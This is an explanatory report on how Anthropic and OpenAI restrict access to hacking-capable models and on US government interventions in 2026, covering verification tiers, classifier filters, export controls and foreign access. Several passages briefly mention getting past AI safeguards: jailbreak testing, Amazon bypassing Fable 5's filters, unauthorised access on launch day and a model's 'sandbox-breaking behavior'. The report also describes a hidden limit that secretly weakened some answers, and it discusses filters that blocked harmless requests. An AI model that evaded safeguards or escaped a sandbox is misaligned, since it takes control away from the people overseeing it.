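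Anthropic began the same month with a short form, *Cyber Use Case*, for people who thought its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. One of them was Helton, the security tester who wrote *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). Helton ran into new blocks that April, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to hand-picked companies. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 6 October, replaced the single level of access with three tiers.

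| Tier | Who may apply | Main work it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised break-in tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
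| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking fixes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, research into flaws |

In the spring, OpenAI took a broader approach to access than Anthropic. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had restricted access to a small cohort, while OpenAI argued for wide distribution with graduated safeguards. That contrast has since faded, and for individuals it has partly reversed. Anthropic includes its newest models, among them Mythos 5.2, in every tier. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for Blue users, but keeps the ordinary ones on its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Red organisations get Astra with fewer refusals, and they need further approval to use the specialised GPT-6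 Cyber. An individual researcher can therefore do approved defensive work with Anthropic's best model but not with OpenAI's.

This comparison covers only the rules for admission. Neither company gives the number of applicants or refusals in its programme documents, so outsiders can't tell which company equips more defenders.

### Checks, refusals and appeals

Under Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals provide government photo identification, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks, control its employees' devices and show that it does this work professionally. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw as evidence. A smaller firm with neither needs a business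 registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

Unknown firms can qualify more easily under these rules than under a test of how many million people an attack would affect. A two-person company that found one notable flaw last month can qualify on that evidence. For the top tier, however, Anthropic reviews every new applicant in depth with the US government and sets no target date for a decision. Glasswing's members moved into that tier without new approval for current models, so the companies chosen in April still have an advantage over those applying now.

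OpenAI requires individuals applying for Daybreak to have a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, and does not offer it in every region. It also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. That criterion has little to do with trustworthiness, and it lets OpenAI prefer a well-known researcher to an equally honest beginner.

Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may refuse an organisation if its main business is outside defence, if its identity cannot be confirmed, or if it operates somewhere the authorities could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might use the capabilities for purposes other than defence. Governments are not excluded, and government teams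 that test their own systems can apply for Red Team Access.

Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. According to a customer's copy of an Anthropic email, posted by Fintable (2026), approved users can contest a particular block through a form for reporting mistakes, but some work, such as developing ransomware, stays blocked even for them.

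OpenAI offers less recourse. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, although some applicants get another attempt. The company has also removed individual Blue users because of its own technical error. It apologised and told them to apply again under current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Neither company describes a way for users who lose access to appeal to anyone outside the company. This is tolerable for a hobbyist, but a testing firm that has promised clients a certain standard of work could lose contracts if its access were withdrawn by mistake.

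### The same model with different permissions

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, at first, for Glasswing's partners. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two differ only in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* screen requests to Fable 5. When a classifier detects a request about, for instance, hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a substitute model.

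As a result, Fable 5 is only about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8. No classifier intervened in more than 95% of sessions, and in those Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 at the same price. In April, companies outside Glasswing had a weaker model than the partners did for every purpose, but after June theirs was weaker only for a few subjects. Most of the commercial advantage that access might have given partners in ordinary programming therefore disappeared.

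The gap between the public and restricted versions consists of permissions, so Anthropic can close it for one customer by changing a setting, without any training, and can reopen it just as quickly. But the public version contains everything the restricted one does, so the gap lasts only as long as the filters work. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. The UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Three days after the launch, Amazon told White House officials that it had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The next section covers the government's response.

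The filters also require Anthropic to monitor how customers use its models. It keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. The company promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Some organisations have exemptions, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data on systems they control. Even so, a company that wants the best public model usually has to let its supplier keep a record of its work. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

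Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later releases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was public while Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The 5.2 versions followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If Anthropic is right, the previous version had blocked many harmless requests, and ordinary users can now get help with them without applying for access.

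The name Mythos has also changed its meaning. Glasswing's partners received Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards lifted, but the safeguards on Mythos 5.2 depend on the user's tier. Someone with Defense Access, for example, is allowed to use it to study malware but not to develop exploits. The biology safeguards stay in place in every tier.

### Who can build security products

Cybersecurity companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June that they now also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access benefits the developers commercially, since they can sell a dangerous capability while keeping control of it.

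Security companies treat approval as worth advertising. Elisity, which sells software that divides networks into small zones to stop intruders from spreading, announced that it was the first company in its market to declare itself a verified participant in Anthropic's programme. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) is a news report on Anthropic's acceptance of another security company. A customer comparing two products could easily read Anthropic's approval as a mark of quality, although Anthropic checks whether a company can be trusted with the model, not whether its products are good.

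The rules on what companies may build matter more than the publicity. By default, Anthropic's approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it offers to clients, and its own staff must operate the model and review the results. Since October, Anthropic has also taken applications for defensive products in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet allow products that let customers type their own instructions. OpenAI bans all customer-facing use under Daybreak and refers interested companies to a separate partner programme.

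There is a sound security reason for these limits. If a vendor built a chat window on top of a model with relaxed safeguards, all of its customers could use the model without being vetted. But the developers that set the limits also compete with these vendors. Anthropic sells Claude Security. OpenAI sells Daybreak, a suite whose tools scan code continuously, investigate findings and prepare repairs, and it recommends its own plugin as the easiest way to use them. An outside vendor has to tell Anthropic what its product does and who will use it, then wait for permission, while Anthropic's own product team doesn't need permission from a competitor.

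No study has yet shown that a vendor lost customers because a developer denied it access. A rejected firm can try the other developer or build on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. These alternatives limit what either developer could gain from favouritism, but they would become less useful if both adopted the same restrictions or if open-weight models fell further behind.

### Would it be better to sell the models to everyone?

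The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that restricted AI models should be on general sale. If a bank and an attacker have the same model, it says, the bank can scan its own source code continuously and close each hole for good, while the attacker has to find a hole that is still open. R Street thinks restrictions mostly hurt the defenders who are not selected for access, because attackers will get comparable tools anyway. It also argues that restrictions encourage companies to seek favour by spending money on lawyers and lobbyists, which large firms can afford more easily than start-ups, instead of on better products.

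R Street supports its point about attackers with a test by Aisle, a company that sells software repairs. Aisle gave eight inexpensive open-weight models code from the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos Preview had found a notable flaw, and all eight detected it. One model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge. But Aisle had already chosen the relevant code. Finding a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, and building a working attack is harder still. The test shows that cheap models can recognise some serious flaws, but it does not show that attackers already had an equivalent of Mythos Preview.

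The bank example assumes that the bank can repair flaws as fast as its model finds them, but many organisations can't. Glasswing produced far more reports than open-source maintainers could handle, and an attacker with an equally good model could have found and exploited the same flaws before they were repaired. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore defend restricted access as a way to gain time for repairs, and compare it to a quarantine. They accept that it also delays useful products, makes it harder for outsiders to check developers' claims about their models, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

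Supporters of vetting can answer both sides. Unlike a closed list, an application process lets in people whom nobody at Anthropic had heard of. It also gives the company more ability than a general release would to identify users, monitor them and remove those who cause harm. Tiers also limit the harm from vetting mistakes. A criminal who gets past the identity check for Defense Access gets help analysing malware but still has to get around the safeguards against writing exploits, an obstacle that an attacker who downloads an open-weight model does not face.

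This argument works well for independent researchers and small testing firms, who know how to use a better model once they have permission, but much less well for a rural hospital. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to run such tools, and that security companies have little incentive to build products for them. They want governments to decide which of these organisations need help first, pay for suitable tools, and send engineers to install them. They cite an American government programme that is spending more than $40 million to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

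Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest working through companies that already handle security for many organisations. A hospital with no security team can benefit from Mythos 5.2 if an approved firm uses it on the hospital's behalf. The rules on serving clients therefore affect protection as well as competition. Refusing or delaying a security firm's access also affects its customers, many of whom could not use the model themselves.

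### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic also used two of Fable 5's safeguards to restrict other AI developers. One is meant to stop rivals from distilling Fable 5 by training their own models on its answers. The other is meant to stop people from using Fable 5 as an engineering assistant to build a frontier model. At launch, users who triggered the distillation safeguard saw a notice that Opus 4.8 was answering. Anthropic hid only the restriction on engineering help. Later accounts have sometimes confused the two. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), for example, describes the distillation safeguard as the hidden one, but the original text contradicts this.

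The passage, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, appeared on page 13 of the 319-page technical report that Anthropic published with the model. If someone asked for help with, say, the software that trains a large model across thousands of chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic could weaken the answer by rewriting the request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or applying a small piece of extra training.

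Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used the model as much as the average customer, roughly three in ten of their requests would have received a deliberately weakened answer. AI companies are probably heavier users than average, which would lower that share, but the people affected could still have received weakened answers regularly.

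Secrecy makes restrictions harder to evade, since users who can see a block know which requests to rephrase. It also prevents users from getting mistakes corrected. Suppose a university researcher asks about a new way to train models and gets a poor answer because a classifier has mislabeled her as a commercial rival. She may decide that her idea is bad, and she won't know to switch to another model or report the error.

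Goldman (2026) collected much of the immediate reaction in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that the company was mainly worried about rivals, especially in China, and reported fears that academic research would suffer.

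Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days. It apologised, said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and began visibly substituting an Opus model, as it already did for hacking and biology. It warned that users might see more mistaken blocks while it refined the new version. It kept the restriction itself, although Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred it dropped. The change addressed the complaint about deception but not Howard's objection.

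### Is blocking distillation a security measure?

The security argument for blocking distillation is stronger than the one for restricting engineering help. A distilled model can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards. If its developer publishes the parameters, anyone can use them, including people whom Anthropic and OpenAI would have refused. A vetted access programme can therefore lose much of its value if rivals are free to copy the model. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it had already caught large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities and use them to train competing models in authoritarian countries.

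The US government made a similar accusation three months later. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The companies included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Distillation is common across the industry and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

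How much protection a block provides depends on how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying, which is disputed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The short delay between the leaders and their followers is consistent with either view, since followers can also learn from the leaders in other ways. Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation profoundly difficult to stop. A realistic aim is to make copying slower and more expensive, which could give defenders more time to prepare but would not by itself stop followers from catching up.

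Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's income, so its commercial and safety motives can't be separated, but the safeguard's design is easier to judge. A block that targets large-scale copying and notifies the user mostly affects those doing the copying, and anyone blocked by mistake at least knows about it. On the available evidence, that is a reasonable tradeoff for slowing the spread of models without safeguards. The same filter would be harder to defend if Anthropic used it against a university group that trains a small model on a few thousand answers.

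The restriction on engineering help needs a better justification. In its revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers whose safeguards may be worse than its own, but admits it is unsure how severe this risk is. A competitor with good safeguards faces the same filter as one with none, because the classifiers look at what a user is trying to build. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5 extensively for research and engineering before its release.

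## When the US government decided who could use new models

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules about who may use their strongest models, but the US government began to intervene in 2026. This was a sharp change for President Donald Trump, who on the first day of his second term had cancelled a requirement for AI companies to submit safety tests to the government. Between April and July 2026, his officials opposed one expansion of access, planned a review process for future models, forced two models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a third.

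| Intervention | Means | Who could use the model meanwhile | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to more Mythos Preview users | Informal objection | About 50 organisations, including the NSA | About five weeks | Anthropic added 150 organisations |
| Order on early government access | Presidential order to agencies, voluntary for companies | The order itself took nobody's access away | No end date | |
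| Ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Some users of the older Mythos Preview, then over 100 US organisations | 18 days | The Commerce Department withdrew it after Anthropic made commitments |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | Request from two White House offices | About 20 organisations | 13 days | OpenAI released the model after government tests |

### The White House objects to a longer list

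The US government was a customer for Mythos Preview before it tried to limit who else could use the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials on 17 April, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to the model at the time. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government networks and spies on foreign ones, was already using Mythos Preview.

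Less than two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the first 50. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared that more users would mean more misuse, and that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use.

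The fear of misuse had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced its limited release, a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model without permission. Every new partner adds accounts that an intruder could steal, so adding partners carries some risk even if Anthropic chooses each one well.

US officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company was short of computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and its new supply deals would take time to help. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. If the officials were right, somebody had to decide which defenders got priority, and the officials wanted the government's own agencies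 to come before 70 organisations that Anthropic had already judged worth protecting.

Officials told Anthropic that they disagreed with the plan, and nobody has reported a legal order behind the objection. But the White House was also drafting an action that would let federal agencies use Anthropic's models despite a Pentagon ban, which followed a contract dispute covered in the next section. A company hoping for that action would be reluctant to ignore an objection from the people drafting it.

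The White House's objection held for about five weeks at most. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that on 2 June Anthropic gave access to more than twice as many additional organisations as the White House had opposed in April. Anthropic had consulted the government first, but it is unclear whether officials had changed their minds, secured enough computing power for their own use or just stopped objecting.

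### What the June order asks of developers

Trump signed an executive order on AI and security the same day. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, in front of technology executives, but cancelled because he disliked the text. Manila Bulletin (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The main change was to how long the government could have a new model before other organisations received it. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

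*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a process through which a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with hacking abilities above a certain threshold. The NSA's director would decide, using classified tests. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could protect critical infrastructure.

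Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as a delay before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and public release. A developer could follow the whole process and release the model to the public the next day, or never release it.

Accounts also differ on whether the process is voluntary. The order calls it a "voluntary framework", and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) agrees that the order is voluntary in form, but points out that it creates substantial procedures,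 including the NSA's classified tests and a period for government review.

The wording supports the voluntary reading, but it does not promise developers that nobody will block their models. Section 3(c) prevents officials from using this part of the order as the legal basis for a licensing system. Officials keep the powers they already have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. So the Commerce Department could ban foreigners from using a model ten days later without breaking the order.

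The order covers a wider range of defenders than Glasswing did at first. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the covered models where appropriate. These organisations often lack the staff to use such tools, and the order provides no new money for them. It also requires a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. This is a sensible response to the backlog that Glasswing had created.

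The order contains no test for who counts as a trusted partner. The NSA's threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every developer. The order also creates no right that a person could enforce against the government in court. An organisation that officials kept off the list would need to base any legal challenge on another law.

### Eighteen days of export controls

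Export controls allow the Commerce Department to require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a *deemed export*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter applying these controls to both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

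Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, wherever they were, including its own employees. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government had acted on a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor because other public models could do the same work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear and public rules.

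Anthropic's other models stayed available, and some of Glasswing's partners kept Mythos Preview. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they still had it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. They kept their access because the letter covered only the two newer models. Some companies therefore still had a model that could build complete attacks, while ordinary customers lost one whose filters were meant to stop it from doing so. There was some logic in this, because Anthropic had vetted the companies, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

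Many defenders lost access too. A group of security leaders asked the government to lift the controls. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* says they complained that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. The damage was probably small, since few organisations could have come to rely on models that were three days old. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more harm, especially where their software called the model automatically.

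On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes this as an approval that Anthropic won. A source told Reuters that the list of cleared organisations had more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). For the next four days, the only "trusted" users of Mythos 5 were American organisations that the government had cleared.

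Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that he listed what the company had agreed to do in return: look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that his department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

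In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, advance copies of its reports on attackers, and significant computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier. Anthropic also tightened Fable 5's filters and warned that the filters would block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

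Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government on restoring access for the other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. The law no longer required a licence, but foreign defenders still had to wait while the company and American officials talked.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing a new model. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" abilities and wanted to be sure it had adequate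 safeguards.

The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20, according to The Stack. It is less clear how much say the government had over who was included. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) says customers needed government clearance, but also reports OpenAI's account that it shared names and the government gave "feedback", which could mean anything from a comment to a veto.

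OpenAI complied but objected to the process. It argued that such restrictions keep the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners who need them." It also said that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found flaws and parts of possible attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack without help. But the company was unsure how people might combine the model with other tools, and it gave this as one of its own reasons for a phased release.

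The restrictions on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. The delay was long enough to test safeguards, but much too short for 20 organisations to find and repair many flaws in their software. Glasswing's partners had taken about two months just to build up a backlog of repairs. The delay is therefore better understood as a government review than as a head start for defenders.

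The White House denied that it had given permission for the wider release. Axios had described the decision as a green light, but an official told the outlet that "no such permission is required or granted." The official said that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies, and that any tests or meetings were voluntary.

This is legally correct as far as anyone outside the government can tell, since no public order or statute obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request and would have preferred not to. The request came less than two weeks after the same government had forced OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, to withdraw two models. Axios reports that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order, so fear of similar treatment can't fully explain why it agreed. Still,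 a company in OpenAI's position would find it hard to refuse.

Lutnick's words also fit poorly with the denial. He had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, and a source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to know that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. When Fable 5 returned, he posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Fortune (2026) says the post was about Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which sounds like political control of the model. The fuller quotation in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* refers to "alignment across the US Government", which more likely means that the agencies agreed with one another.

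The June order does not explain the GPT-5.6 episode either. Its 60-day deadline had not passed, so the voluntary framework did not exist yet. Even under the finished framework, the 30 days would have come before the trusted partners received the model, whereas officials asked OpenAI to release the model only to trusted partners. Quartz (2026) concludes that the limits went beyond what Trump had signed.

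### A new danger, or leverage over companies?

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported early reactions from the industry, where many people thought the export controls had little to do with security. Some saw another attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had also criticised Fable 5's hidden limit, could not tell whether the controls were a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that an administration in favour of selling advanced AI chips to China would ban Britons from using American models.

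Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, and that officials were doing roughly what the company's own warnings implied they should. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, then sold the public a version that relied on filters to contain the danger. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a company that keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect officials to believe it eventually.

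The best evidence that officials were responding to a new danger is that OpenAI also had to limit a model with similar abilities, though it had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. Both restrictions were short and ended after technical work on safeguards. None of the reported conditions for lifting the export controls required Anthropic to give the military what it wanted, as one would expect if the government had used the controls to pressure the company in that dispute.

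Some evidence also supports the other reading. OpenAI received a request and kept control of its launch date, while Anthropic received a binding order on a Friday evening that took effect immediately and came with no written explanation. If Anthropic was right that uncontrolled models could do the same things, the order removed little danger. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after they were changed, and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but if its account is accurate, the government's own experts had little criticism of the version the government had pulled.

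Anthropic could have lost investors' confidence as well as a few weeks of sales. Earlier in June, it had confidentially filed to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn suggests that the order could make investors doubt whether the company could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling it out. Anthropic would therefore probably have offered generous terms to end the dispute quickly, whatever officials had intended.

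The public evidence does not settle the government's motive. The events fit an inexperienced government reacting to a real danger better than they fit a plan to subdue Anthropic, mainly because of what happened to OpenAI. Either way, officials gained leverage over Anthropic. The commitment to cooperate on future models has no stated end, and current officials, or later ones with worse intentions, can threaten to bring back the controls.

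Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime." A formal licensing law would at least set out what a company has to prove, who decides and where it can appeal. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear an informal system without these rules leaves the government free to favour some companies over others. The lack of rules also affects would-be defenders, because an organisation that wasn't on the list of 20 or the list of 100 had no published standard to meet.

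Both companies asked for a more predictable process. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for how serious a safeguard failure is, so that governments would have an agreed standard for when to act. The Financial Times reported in early July that the White House was speeding up its own work on a systematic approach, with large roles for CAISI and the NSA. By October, the government was helping Anthropic review every new applicant for the top tier of its access programme. Members of Congress have since proposed formal powers, which a later section describes.

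### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps governments and companies across the Union prepare for attacks. It is a defender by almost any definition, but no EU agency was among Glasswing's first members. EU officials lobbied for access after the April launch. In late May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency with Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

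Less than two weeks later, the export controls cut ENISA off. The ban covered foreign nationals as a group, so it applied to the EU's official defender just as it did to foreign criminals. When Lutnick lifted the controls, only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 at first. ENISA began testing it in September, about three months after the offer.

Washington was not responsible for all of that delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides also spent months arguing over what kind of access ENISA would have. They settled on defensive use only. Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell how many weeks of the delay were due to the American restrictions and how many to ordinary negotiation.

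By the time ENISA started, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive. According to an insider, Britain's AISI did not get the new version either, even though it had been one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. ENISA still had a better model than any available for download, but because GLM-5.3 had come out in August, the delay had used up much of the agency's head start.

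This shows a practical problem with any standing defender advantage that depends on one country. The advantage depends on which version of a model a defender has, and that country must decide again who can use each new version. American partners who receive a model in June and its successor in September are always near the frontier. If a foreign agency gets each model three months late, its attackers may have nearly caught up by then.

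The Commission and ENISA are working on a European plan for structured access to advanced models. The plan includes a secure testing platform, which they expect to have ready by the end of 2026. The platform could address the American concern that a model might leak from a poorly protected foreign office, but it would not give the EU a legal right to the models it hopes to test there.

### Countries with less bargaining power

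Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for the EU to have its own AI. Their concern goes beyond the models of June 2026. If a hospital group, tax office or power company builds its work around an American model, American officials can interrupt that work without consulting the country where it takes place. Schoemaker points out in *The Off-Switch Problem* that these users have no voice in the government that sets the terms.

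The EU at least had enough influence to get an offer. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list, from a person familiar with the matter, of countries in Glasswing's June expansion. The list names 14 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America. It is incomplete, since Anthropic said the expansion covered more than 15 countries. Even so, it suggests that friendly relations with the United States and a large economy mattered more than how badly a country needed help.

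Exclusion harms even a country that never planned to use the model. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that outsiders also miss early warnings, the chance to evaluate a model and time to prepare. A bank in Nairobi gets the Windows fixes like everyone else, but its own software may have flaws that no Glasswing partner has any reason to look for. Kenyan officials may not learn what the new models can do until attackers have something similar.

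Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes the most detailed argument about Africa. African governments had no part in the dispute between Anthropic and the US government, got no warning when access stopped, and could not appeal. Europe depends on American technology too, but African institutions have less money, fewer researchers and almost no AI infrastructure to fall back on or bargain with. Abdillahi compares them to foreign customers in the 1990s, who got deliberately weakened encryption because of American export controls.

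American officials have a serious case for caution. The administration said it was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the models. A foreign service with a week's access to a strong hacking model might find security flaws it could exploit for years, and nobody could take that knowledge back. The harm from a delay of a few weeks is much easier to undo. Officials also had evidence that access lists could fail, since unauthorised users had got into Mythos on its first day. Because American companies build these models, the United States would face much of the blame if one enabled a disaster abroad.

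On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison is a poor guide to how long restrictions can work, because anyone could download GLM-5.3 within two months. The American case for restrictions is strongest for short delays while someone tests a new model's safeguards or fixes the most dangerous flaws.

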